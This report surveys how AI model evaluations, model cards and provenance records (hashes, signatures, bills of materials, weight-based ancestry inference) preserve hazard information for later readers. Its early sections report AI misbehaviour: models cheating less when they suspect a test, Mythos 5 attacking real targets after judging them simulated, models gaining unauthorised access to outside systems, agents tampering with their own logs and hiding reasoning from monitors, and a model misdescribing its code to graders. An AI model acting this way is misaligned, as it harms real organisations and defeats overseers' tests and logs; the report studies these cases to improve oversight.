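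*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2. The model had an opportunity to cheat, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". With the line added, the share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. The result may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the added line hints at the purpose of the test.

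An evaluation record should include how often the model mentioned or considered a test, and whether its behaviour changed when it did. Developers report the frequency more readily than the change in behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that, according to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test influenced the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It criticises the card for giving little or no indication of how the behaviour changed, so readers can't tell which way to adjust their confidence.

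Bad behaviour in a test matters even if the model thought nothing was real, so a later reader should not dismiss a recorded failure because the transcript contains the words "this is probably a simulation". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the AISI incident. In them, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

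### Shared formats and repeated tests

Researchers have started to agree on a standard form for evaluation records. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) presents a format for results from leaderboards, papers and testing software. Each record lists who ran the evaluation, the model, the generation settings, how the testers calculated the score and, if available, the model's individual answers. This is more than the score, date and link in Hugging Face's sample file.

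A valid record in this format could also lack two of the things a later reader needs most, the date testers ran the evaluation and the identifiers of the questions they used. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a related project on presenting such records to readers, lists both fields as optional and requires only such fields as the name of the evaluation and the dataset. This is reasonable for a format that covers older results, because most were published without these details and stricter rules would probably exclude them. A company that writes records for its own future staff does not have this problem and should fill in the optional fields.

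Small omissions from a published evaluation can make its results hard to reproduce. In 2023 Hugging Face's staff investigated why the language model LLaMA 65B scored lower on their leaderboard than in Meta's paper. They compared three programs for running the same multiple-choice test, MMLU. Two gave the model 63.7% and 63.6%, and the third gave it 48.8%. The programs used the same questions but worded the prompts differently and had different ways of deciding which answer the model had chosen. One used the letter the model wrote, another used whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability, and the third compared the probabilities of the full answers.

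The chat template can also affect results. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without it. The template lowered the accuracy of all six, usually by a substantial amount. The researchers also tried to reproduce an earlier study, whose code showed that it had used the template for three models but not for a fourth. If that code had been private, they might never have known about the template. They couldn't compare overall scores on one benchmark because the earlier study gave separate results for 13 subjects and no total.

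### What transcripts preserve

Evaluation transcripts, unlike summary scores, can help later readers answer questions that the testers didn't think to ask. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 stored transcripts.

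That search missed some incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, which it couldn't have done if it had kept only scores. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged and found nothing else as serious.

The AISI incident with Mythos 5 is similar. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, so the natural score is how often it succeeded. But a table of success rates would not show that in nine of the 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

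Transcripts also let readers check the grader. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions, the model seemed so honest that the automatic graders appeared to be wrong. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's code differed slightly from the ones it had described. A reader with only the graders' verdicts could not have told whether they were right, and one with only the model's final summaries would have wrongly judged the model honest.

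Evaluation logs may become less informative, because models increasingly work without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra, without showing any working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor. Its agents have also tried to tamper with their own logs, although METR found no evidence that any had successfully altered the reasoning. Testers should store transcripts, with a checksum, where the model under test can't edit them.

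Developers and testers have several reasons for not publishing transcripts. Transcripts contain the test questions, which future models could then learn in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives overfitting and contamination as the reasons for reporting top scores only on tasks that aren't public. Transcripts of successful attacks can teach others to attack, and transcripts of real use contain customers' data. Competition is another reason. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the full reasoning from users.

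Some of these are good reasons not to put everything online, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold transcripts from a few outside reviewers. It helps if the reviewers disclose what they saw. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, begin by explaining that their METR review relied only on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing. Someone who reads the review in five years will know that it isn't an independent check of the transcripts.

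Hardly any of the objections apply to run 31. The testers wrote their own questions about ordinary medicines, and the answers would not help an attacker. The company could publish all 50 transcripts and keep a second set of questions private, in case a future model has memorized the first set.

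## What the writers and users of model documentation report

The tester would have needed perhaps an afternoon to explain the dosage note in full. Researchers have asked model publishers why they often skip this work, and model users how they manage without it.

### A survey of both groups

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face (producers) and 95 who use the site's models in software on GitHub (users). They took email addresses from public GitHub profiles, which covered 5,981 of 90,351 producers. In April and May 2026 they emailed a random sample of each group and others who had been active in the previous six months. About 7% of the producers and 5% of the users they emailed took part.

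Only 22% of the producers said they fully document more than 80% of their models. Of those who answered a question about the reasons, 64% said time pressure always or often got in the way, and 38% said the same about the difficulty of capturing every technical detail. A lack of suitable tools was blamed by 13%, and 28% cited little demand for detailed documentation. Those 28% may be misjudging their readers, since 32% of users listed incomplete or unclear documentation among their three main worries about reusing a model, compared with 18% of producers.

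The two groups also disagreed about where information belongs, with significantly different answers for 16 of 20 kinds of information. For example, 68% of producers put the training configuration in the README, while users most often expected it in a separate configuration file (42%). Some of the disagreement is only about names. Most producers put test results in the README, and users most often expected them in the model card, but on Hugging Face these are the same file. Real differences in location matter for safety, because someone who looks for a hazard note in the wrong place may conclude that there is no hazard.

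When documentation is missing, users compare the model's page with its GitHub repository, papers and online discussions. They also run small tests or switch to another model. Only 9% of those who answered said that choosing a model was hard. Ajibode and colleagues think the 40% who found it easy have developed good workarounds, but the survey doesn't establish this, and some may need little documentation. The workarounds are also better at finding ordinary defects than rare hazards. For example, a developer who tries the dosage model on a few questions in English will find that it works well.

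Only 28% of producers and 31% of users said they had traced a model's lineage further back than its immediate parent. Stalnaker and colleagues found a median lineage of four models, so most people who use the last model in such a chain would never reach the original's card. The most common obstacles to tracing were information scattered across several sites and base models that their creators hadn't documented. People who suspect a flaw in a parent model mostly test their own model or application rather than trace dependencies. Testing is sensible after fine-tuning, but people will only test for a flaw if they have heard about it.

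All these figures are self-reported, and producers may be generous in calling their documentation "complete". People who answered a 15-minute questionnaire from strangers may also care more about the subject than those who ignored it. Probably few respondents work at large AI laboratories, since 64% of the producers publish one to five models a year. Ajibode and colleagues warn that companies with closed models may work differently. The survey also provides little information about hazards in particular. Its list of eleven risks included hidden biases and security flaws, but not a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

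### Why the person who knows doesn't write it down

When people say they had no time for documentation, they usually gave priority to something else. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners, eight of them at large technology companies. One, who was leading a documentation effort, said colleagues got very little out of the model cards they wrote and saw no reason to write something down "if it's in my head". Some engineers said documentation didn't count towards promotion, and a start-up founder called it a "luxury".

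These people are behaving reasonably, since documentation takes the writer an afternoon now and may save somebody else a week in two years. A company has some reason to correct this imbalance when the later reader is its own employee, but much less when the reader is the developer in Lisbon, who pays it nothing and will never meet anyone there.

Paying staff for an afternoon to write documentation would not solve the whole problem, because the writer still remembers the context and can't easily see what is missing. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 14 practitioners at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. The researchers asked each practitioner to document a dataset they had recently worked with, using 51 questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*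 (2018), a proposed standard for describing data.

Only one of the 11 completed forms analysed was consistently detailed. Many participants left terms, tools and the data's contents unexplained. One said their team had never thought of documenting a dataset so that outsiders could understand it without asking. When participants didn't know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one checked an answer with a colleague. Five said there was nothing the dataset shouldn't be used for. A few researchers in *Talking datasets* (2019) showed the same confidence, believing their data could "speak for themselves" to anyone with similar expertise.

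Haste probably explains some of these sparse answers. The form was long, nobody rewarded the participants for filling it in, and most had chosen data that would never leave the company. The study can't show whether they forgot to explain something or didn't bother. But the unexplained terms closely resemble "run 31" and "the standard system prompt", which the dosage team also used without thinking to explain them.

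Before the study, one of the teams had found that an undocumented dataset was useless to it, however good the data, because nobody knew where the data came from. The team then began to keep a short record of each dataset's origin. This is only one team's experience, but it suggests a simple exercise for a company, in which people work from someone else's old notes before they write their own. Documentation can also help the people who write it. One participant said it would be useful if it kept them out of trouble and stopped people from interrupting them with questions.

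Chang and Custis's interviewees recommended making documentation a condition of launch or a task in the project plan, and asking its readers for feedback. Many also kept rough notes as they worked and tidied them up later. Rough notes seem especially useful for recording hazards, because testers write them before they forget why a test mattered, and the notes remain available if a tester leaves before tidying them up. One interviewee described a model that changed many times within a few months and whose owner then left the company.

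*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of industry studies, reports that some companies have gone further and judge staff partly on documentation. This gives the writer a personal reason to do the work. The review also found that some practitioners worried documentation would become a compliance exercise, much as Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had. Chang and Custis collected their recommendations from interviews and didn't measure whether any produced documents that later readers understood.

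### What prompts improved

Some evidence suggests that readers benefit from carefully written documentation. Heger and colleagues describe an experiment by Karen Boyd in which data scientists and engineers considered using a dataset for a particular purpose. Those given a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. However, Boyd wrote the datasheet herself, so the result shows the effect of a good datasheet, and few of the forms in the later study were good.

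Getting people to write good documentation is hard. Hugging Face mildly encouraged it by labelling every README a "model card" and publishing training material. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, compared 50 of the site's cards with 30 GitHub documents that didn't mention model cards, and found about the same amount of information in both. Another 52 model cards, from companies and GitHub projects, covered more. Across all 132 documents, only 32% described uses to avoid.

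The researchers then built DocML, a tool that displays a model card's sections beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains each section, links to good examples, and flags empty sections before the user exports the card. It also connects parts of the card to the code they describe.

They tested it with 16 people, half of whom worked without it. Everyone first learned what a model card should contain, then received a poor one with three planted errors that contradicted the code. The participants did not know about the errors. Each had about 40 minutes to choose a model, develop another and improve the documentation.

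| Result | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who added ethical considerations | 3 | 0 |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The prompts may have broadened what people wrote about, but three people are not many. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would be in the DocML group is:

> 8/16 × 7/15 × 6/14 = 10%

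DocML helped more clearly with finding the relevant code. Seven of the eight people who had it used its links to do this, while most of the others had to scroll through the file. But the links didn't help people notice false statements. Everyone in both groups corrected only one or two of the three planted errors. People may do better once they know the tool, and a 40-minute session can't show whether they would keep a card up to date for a year.

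An empty "Known hazards" heading might have prompted the dosage team to write its note. But once they had filled in the section, the heading would not have helped them notice that no one else would understand "run 31".

### Cards written by AI

Many of the practitioners in these studies wanted software to write the documentation for them. *Datasheets for Datasets* argues against this because its questions are meant to make people think about their data. Each side is right about some sections of the card.

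Language models were poor at documenting AI models when *Unlocking Model Insights* (2023) tested them with 20 standard questions about each of 25 models. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) got much better results in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They chose 48 popular models with long, detailed cards, hid the cards, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the other files in each repository and the model's research paper if there was one. Gemini had to cite a source for every statement and write "Insufficient information" where the files gave no answer.

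A jury of AI models found 26 of the 48 new cards (54%) entirely correct and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. This is impressive, but the check was lenient, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself a juror. The jurors also only checked statements against the files that the card cited, so a card that left out a serious hazard could still count as entirely correct.

The empty sections are more informative. The table compares the original cards with the AI-written ones. For the 26 models that had a research paper, it also compares the original cards with a second set that Gemini wrote without the paper.

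| Section | Empty in original cards | Empty in AI-written cards | Empty without the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| How the training data was prepared | 42% | 15% | 15% |
| Uses to avoid | 40% | 33% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 27% | 31% | 69% |
| Caveats | 6% | 25% | 54% |
| Recommendations | 6% | 23% | 77% |
| Why the developers chose the training data | 35% | 44% | 100% |

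Gemini could recover technical facts from the files and described the preparation of the training data more often than the developers had. But it left the caveats empty four times as often as they did. Without the paper, it never found why the developers chose the training data. Most derivative models probably have no paper of their own, so the last column better shows what AI could write for them.

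A filled section can also be wrong. In the card for OpenAI's speech recogniser whisper-large-v3, Gemini copied a technical setting of 80 from the paper, but the model's configuration file gives 128. The paper presumably describes an earlier version. An AI writer that relies on an old document can therefore include outdated information in a new card.

Toma and colleagues also had an AI model rearrange the original cards to fit a standard template. It kept a median of 94% of the information but tended to drop details such as practical tips and the developers' reasons for their decisions. It also added new material to the ethical considerations of 15 cards, mostly by copying the template's instructions. For one DeepSeek model, it added broad claims about safety practices that weren't in the original card. A developer who uses such a tool needs to check every safety statement by hand.

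Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. An AI agent with the dosage model's files could find line 4 in the chat template and see that it sends people to a pharmacist. If it also ran enough tests, it might rediscover the Portuguese fault. But it couldn't find out that the team had tried other wordings that failed, or that the dose limit came from a doctor over lunch, unless somebody had written this down. It might also give a plausible but wrong reason for line 4, and a later maintainer would have no way to tell that it was wrong.

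Using AI makes more sense while the tester is still there. Software can fill in the model version, settings and scores, which would relieve some of the time pressure producers complain about. An AI model can then interview the tester about the rest, much like the interactive tool many engineers asked for in Chang and Custis's interviews. It can also stand in for a new employee, try to repeat run 31 with only the note and the original model, and list everything it had to guess.

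## Tools that tie documentation to a model and trace its ancestry

A hazard note can't help someone who never receives it, however fully it is explained. Several tools can attach a note to a model or help a reader find the earlier model that the note describes. Most come from software security and were designed mainly to guard against tampering.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different code, so two people can compare hashes to find out whether they have the same file. Archivists use hashes to check that a file has not changed, a property they call fixity. The publisher adds a digital signature to show who published the file.

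OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, has published a standard for signing AI models. With the method recommended in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a guide from an open-source signing project, signing and checking work like this:

1. The publisher's software calculates a hash for every file in the model's folder and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account. The certificate expires after a short time, long enough to sign one model.
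3. The software signs the whole list and saves the signature in a separate file.
4. The user's software checks the signature, recalculates the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If everything matches, the user knows that this account signed these files. The list also covers the model card if it was in the folder, so the check should fail if someone has deleted the dosage note from the card. Users can therefore use a signature to detect when a direct copy of a model has lost part of its documentation. The software only compares hashes, so it can't detect that a note is out of date or unintelligible.

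The signature could also contain the warning itself. The documentation for the signing library *model-signing 1.1.1* mentions storing model card information in the signed statement, but only as an idea for the future.

Signing used to be rare. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), outsiders couldn't check those signatures independently because Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue, and Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has tried out a system that signs models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF.

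Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that companies still have to set up the check by hand on the servers that download and run models. A valid signature also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models in public code, and the people who uploaded those models could have signed every one of them.

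### Quantised copies

Any change to the weights changes their hash, so the hospital group's model would fail a check against the company's signature, just as a malicious copy would. The group can sign its own model, but that signature proves only that the group published it, not that it started from the dosage model.

A user might be able to check that a quantised copy came from the original weights by repeating the conversion and seeing whether the result is identical to the download. Software developers already do similar checks on ordinary programs, and over 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass.

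*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable weight files. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and the type of processor, partly because GGUF has no standard field for it. As a result, none gave an outsider everything needed for an exact rebuild. Only 19 of the model cards gave the version of the conversion software.

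Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories, all by a publisher who discloses more than most. With only the information on the cards, they couldn't reproduce any of the four 4-bit files. They identified two missing details:

- **The recipe.** The cards said "Q4_K_M", but in three of the four models the publisher had stored some parts at higher precision than the standard recipe does.
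- **The rounding.** To calculate a × b + c, some builds of the software round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only once. The software uses such calculations to choose a scale for each block of weights, so a tiny difference can change the numbers it stores.

With both details supplied, seven of the eight files came out identical on a common type of processor, but the eighth, made with an older release, never did. Making the rounding consistent worsened a standard measure of text prediction by only 0.06%.

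"The Q4_K_M copy" may not identify one particular file, so an evaluation record for a quantised model should include the file's hash.

An approximate match can't rule out tampering. Liu and Tsai changed one part of a small model so slightly that their statistical checks couldn't distinguish the changes from ordinary rounding differences, yet the altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

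They propose that whoever quantises a model should sign a record of the original weights' hash, the recipe, the calibration data and the software settings. Independent people could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log. For the dosage model, this would let users of the quantised copy reliably trace it to the original and its hazard note. Users would still have to test whether line 4 works in the copy.

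### Build provenance and bills of materials

Liu and Tsai's signed record is an example of build provenance, an account of how someone made a file and what they made it from. The best-known framework for this in software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA records have general-purpose fields for inputs and settings, where a model's maker could list the hash of each parent model. The hospital group's record would then still point to version 2.1 of the dosage model after the company changed its web page.

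The two main standards for bills of materials, which list what a system contains, are SPDX and CycloneDX. Both now have sections for AI models, including several fields that could hold parts of the dosage note:

| Standard | Field | What the company could enter |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0, AI profile | Limitation | The whole note, as free text |
| SPDX 3.0, AI profile | Safety risk assessment | One of four levels, from "low" to "serious" |
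| CycloneDX | Technical limitations | The whole note, as free text |
| CycloneDX | Ethical considerations | The name of the risk and how to reduce it, here by keeping line 4 |

The free-text fields are the useful ones. A risk level of "high" wouldn't tell the developer in Lisbon which line to keep.

These fields are mostly empty in practice. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* examines automatically generated records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Only 9.8% of the records had a safety risk assessment, and none had anything under intended use or ethical considerations. The zeros are probably due more to the generator than to the model cards, since many cards do describe intended uses. Nearly every record had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text.

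The generator also gives each record a score out of 100 for completeness, and the average was 54. That is less reassuring than it sounds. The scoring method awards 20 points for basic structure, which every record has, and up to 20 for metadata, 20 for identity and licence, 30 for model card information and 10 for links. It then takes off 5% if many important fields are missing. A record with the lowest result found in each category would get:

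> (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5) × 0.95 ≈ 46.6

This equals the lowest score in the study. A model can therefore earn nearly half the total points while getting 1.8 of the 30 for model card information. A company that set its pass mark at 45 would accept all 97,940 models.

Ordinary software has had bills of materials for longer, and they still contain many errors and omissions. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) ran three popular bill-of-materials generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lockfile, where the installation software records the exact version of every component.

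| Generator | Components found in JavaScript projects | Components found in Rust projects |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |
| cdxgen | 98.7–99.9% | 99.3–100% |

Most of the differences came from unclear standards rather than programming errors. The generators' developers had made different assumptions, for example about which components to count and how to name them. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists.

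An empty component list is dangerous because readers may take it to mean that the program has no components. An empty hazard field is also ambiguous, because the testers may have found no hazards or nobody may have run any tests. Whoever fills in the field should state which.

Missing version numbers also cause trouble. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that 74.4% of detected components had no explicit version. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a study of the lists that GitHub generates automatically, security tools must either report too many flaws or ignore the component when its version is missing. Similarly, if the company fixed the fault in version 2.2, someone who reads only that a model derives from "the dosage model" can't tell whether it derives from a version with the fault.

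Ajibode and colleagues point out that AI bills of materials are not yet widely adopted or well supported by tools. It is also unclear how they should relate to signatures. In a discussion on Sigstore's project, the contributor ralphbean asks whether a model's signature should include the hashes of its bill of materials and other signed records. Without those hashes, someone could replace the current bill of materials with an older one that lacks the dosage note, and both signatures would still be valid.

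### Metadata in the weight file

A GGUF file's description field can hold the dosage note, so that a single hash of the file covers both the note and the weights. When Liu and Tsai repeated conversions from a full-precision GGUF file to a quantised one, only some local file paths in the metadata changed. A note in the full-precision file should therefore reach every quantised copy made from it, without the person doing the conversion having to remember it.

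However, correcting the note creates a new file with a new hash, and existing copies keep the old wording. The note should therefore include a permanent identifier that readers can use to look for corrections. This helps with detachment and makes staleness easier to discover for readers who check.

### Declared parents

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that Hugging Face doesn't verify the parents people name in the `base_model` field.

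Lu and colleagues found a field naming the parent model in 53.5% of 191,375 repositories in May 2026. Stalnaker and colleagues found one in only 15.4% of theirs, but the two samples are very different. Lu and colleagues searched specifically for compact and derived models, whose makers have more reason to name a parent, so the 53.5% doesn't apply to the whole site.

They mainly asked whether a librarian could identify, cite and preserve such a model from public records. They looked for evidence of what the model is, how it relates to a research paper, which model it came from, and what its makers released. Of 2,214 papers, 90.7% offered at least one useful clue. Only 18.1% had both usable evidence of the parent model and released code or other material, and 6.1% met a stricter standard that required usable evidence of the parent, a direct link, and a concrete asset such as weights or data.

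Even the 6.1% figure overstates the evidence useful for tracing a hazard, because it counts evidence of a model's family, such as "Llama", as evidence of its parent. A reader who knows only the family can't tell whether the dosage note applies. When an expert on the team reviewed 200 papers, 79.0% had enough evidence to identify a family, but only 28.0% clearly supported one main parent.

Merged models were the hardest to classify. The team's software sorted repositories into five types, and an expert checked 60 of each. The label was clearly right for all the fine-tunes, adapters and quantised models, for 71.7% of the base models, and for 55.0% of the merged or mixed ones. A repository may contain a merged model that someone has also converted to another format, so a single label doesn't describe it well.

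Lu and colleagues propose a minimum record with seven fields:

| Field | What it states |
|---|---|
| `artifact_role` | Whether the model is, for example, a base model, a fine-tune or a merge |
| `package_form` | The form in which people receive it, such as an adapter or a quantised file |
| `paper_repository_relation` | Whether a paper introduces the model, uses it or only compares it with others |
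| `upstream_relation_type` | How it relates to an earlier model, for example as a fine-tune or a student |
| `provenance_evidence_tier` | How strong the evidence for that relation is |
| `release_asset_types` | Whether the makers released weights, code, data or test material |
| `license_access_signal` | The licence and any limits on access |

None of the seven fields covers hazards, which is understandable in a record meant for cataloguing. But a librarian could fill them all in for the hospital group's model without mentioning Portuguese. An eighth field could link to the hazard notes for that exact version.

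Hazard notes could usefully borrow the field for strength of evidence, to record whether a warning is based on a test of the file, copied from the parent model's card, or assumed from the model's family.

### Working out the parents from the weights

If nobody declared a model's parent, comparing weights may still identify it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so a derivative's weights stay much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model.

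Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights at the same positions in every model and compares them, so it needs to download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It also reads quantised GGUF files. A 4-bit copy of the language model Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

In a test on 13 models with well-documented origins, the tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time, and it raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Because these samples are small, the results are compatible with missing up to 16% of parents and raising false alarms in up to 2.1% of comparisons, by the formula used for recipe cards. These limits are optimistic because the formula assumes independent tests, and many of the comparisons involved the same models.

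Similarity between two models doesn't show which came first. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding a third model from the same family and treating each model as a point whose coordinates are its weights. Fine-tuning the same parent for different purposes usually moves it in almost unrelated directions, which in a space with billions of dimensions means nearly at right angles. The parent and its two children then form a triangle with an angle of about 90 degrees at the parent and, if both children moved the same distance, about 45 degrees at each child.

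> cosine at the parent = cos 90° = 0
>
> cosine at a child = cos 45° ≈ 0.71

The method therefore measures the cosine of the angle at each of the two candidates and chooses the candidate with the lower value as the parent. On real language models, the average cosine was 0.02 at the parent and 0.55 at the child. Across 176 models in 16 families, the method chose correctly 95.3% of the time. Li and colleagues checked its choices against the parents people had declared on Hugging Face, so some of the apparent errors could be mistakes in those declarations.

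Their method only works on models that someone already knows are related. To identify related models, they tested an existing method that compares models' outputs. It recognised 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs (91%) and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. That false-alarm rate works well for checking one suspected parent, but a search through 10,000 unrelated models would produce about four false matches.

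Merged models need a different calculation, because each weight in the merge is roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. If two parents come from the same base, modelDNA looks for the shares *a* and *b* that fit best:

> merge ≈ base + *a* × (parent 1 − base) + *b* × (parent 2 − base)

Without subtracting the base, the parents are too alike for the calculation to separate them. The maker of Monarch-7B, a merge of three parents, published their shares as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, partly because two of the parents were very similar.

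The user has to give the tool a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool gave a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that is designed for models with several ancestors and controls how often it leaves one out. The paper reports a coverage rate of 96% and an average of 2.1 models on the resulting list when two of 50 candidates were true relatives.

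These methods have other gaps that matter for hazard notes:

- Comparing weights can't connect a distilled model with its teacher, even if it has learned the teacher's bad habits. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a method that correctly separates distilled models from true descendants.
- Closely related versions can be impossible to separate. One fine-tuned model could match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B equally well. For the dosage model, a match with both 2.1 and 2.2 would leave the reader unsure whether the fault was there to begin with.
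- At 4 bits or less, modelDNA can't distinguish a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned model, although a fine-tuned model needs more thorough testing.

The results are also statistical, so they are a weak basis for accusations. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of models made by Huawei and Alibaba, while unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Someone looking for hazard notes can act on much weaker evidence, because picking the wrong parent model only leads to some unnecessary testing.

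### A merged model that someone then quantises

Suppose an uploader merges version 2.1 of the dosage model with a model that writes friendlier replies. Both are fine-tunes of the same base model. Another person converts the merged model to GGUF, quantises it to 4 bits and uploads the file. A pharmacy downloads only that file.

| Tool | After the merge | After quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| The company's signature | Doesn't match the new weights | Doesn't match |
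| The uploader's signature | Proves who published the merge | Doesn't match the quantised weights |
| Build provenance | Can identify both parents exactly, if the uploader records them | Reaches the pharmacy only if it looks for the record |
| Bill of materials | Includes the hazard only if the uploader copied it to the new card or entered it by hand | Needs the same work again |
| `base_model` field | Can name both parents | Can name the merge, on a page the pharmacy may never open |
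| Description in the GGUF file | Doesn't exist yet | Holds the note if someone entered it during the conversion |
| Ancestry inference | Can estimate the parents' shares, given a list that includes them | Might still work, but finds parents, not warnings |

The note is most likely to disappear at the merge, because the README that mergekit generates doesn't include the hazards of the parent models. Even if the uploader adds the note to the card by hand, it can disappear when the second person uploads a file without the card. Both people have to remember the note for it to survive, and the second may know nothing about the dosage model.

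The uploader could avoid the second loss by publishing a full-precision GGUF file alongside the merge, with the note in its description field. Quantising that file would normally copy the note into the new file automatically. The description field is the only tool in the table that would put the warning in the file the pharmacy downloaded.

The uploader shouldn't copy the note word for word, however, because it may not be true of the merge. A better description would be (the details are invented):

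> This model was merged from dosage model 2.1 and a conversation model. Without its safety instruction, dosage model 2.1 gave unsafe doses in 22 of 50 tests in Portuguese. With the instruction, it gave none. We have not tested this merge, with or without the instruction. Do not use it for medicine doses until you have repeated the test on it. The test questions and any corrections are listed under hazard DM-1.

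If the pharmacy's file has no note, ancestry inference is the best remaining option, but a poor one. modelDNA's reference database covers 37 well-known base models, so a scan would probably identify the common base rather than the dosage model. To find the dosage model, the pharmacy would have to suspect it already and add it to the candidates. Bin Adil and Aamir also tested merges and quantised copies separately, so it is uncertain how well the tool would recover each model's share of a quantised merge.

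### What a valid signature is worth

A signature can show that a document hasn't been altered since it was signed, but the document may still be false. If the hospital group had signed its model together with the card it copied, the card would pass every signature check, even though its claim that line 4 prevents unsafe doses isn't true of the group's model. A busy engineer who sees "verified" beside the card may trust it more than an unsigned one. One could argue that signing may therefore make stale documentation more dangerous, and that the effort would be better spent on tests.

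The objection is right about what a signature proves, and software shouldn't display "verified" without stating what it has verified. But test results still need something like a signature. "No unsafe answers in 50" is useful only if the reader knows which file the testers used, and a hash identifies that file. A signature also shows who made the claim, so the reader knows whom to ask or blame, and makes it harder to delete an embarrassing result from a copy unnoticed.

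The signer doesn't have to be the model's developer, either. Liu and Tsai's proposed log would collect signed reports from independent people who had repeated a conversion, and a similar log could do the same for safety tests. An entry might record that a named hospital put the 50 dosage questions to a model file with a given hash on a given date and counted 15 unsafe answers. If the copied card gave a different result, a reader who looked up the file's hash would see the contradiction. The signatures wouldn't show who was right, but the reader would know that the safeguard needed another test.

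If the company puts the dosage test package in the folder before signing the folder, the signature covers the explanation as well as the note. Signing alone doesn't make a note easier to understand.

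## What laws and developers' policies require to be kept

Hashes, bills of materials and description fields are useful only if somebody provides them. Most people who publish a model don't have to, but laws and company policies require some of them to. How much these requirements help a later reader depends on what a developer must record, how long they must keep it, who receives it, and whether it has to be understandable.

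### High-risk systems in the EU

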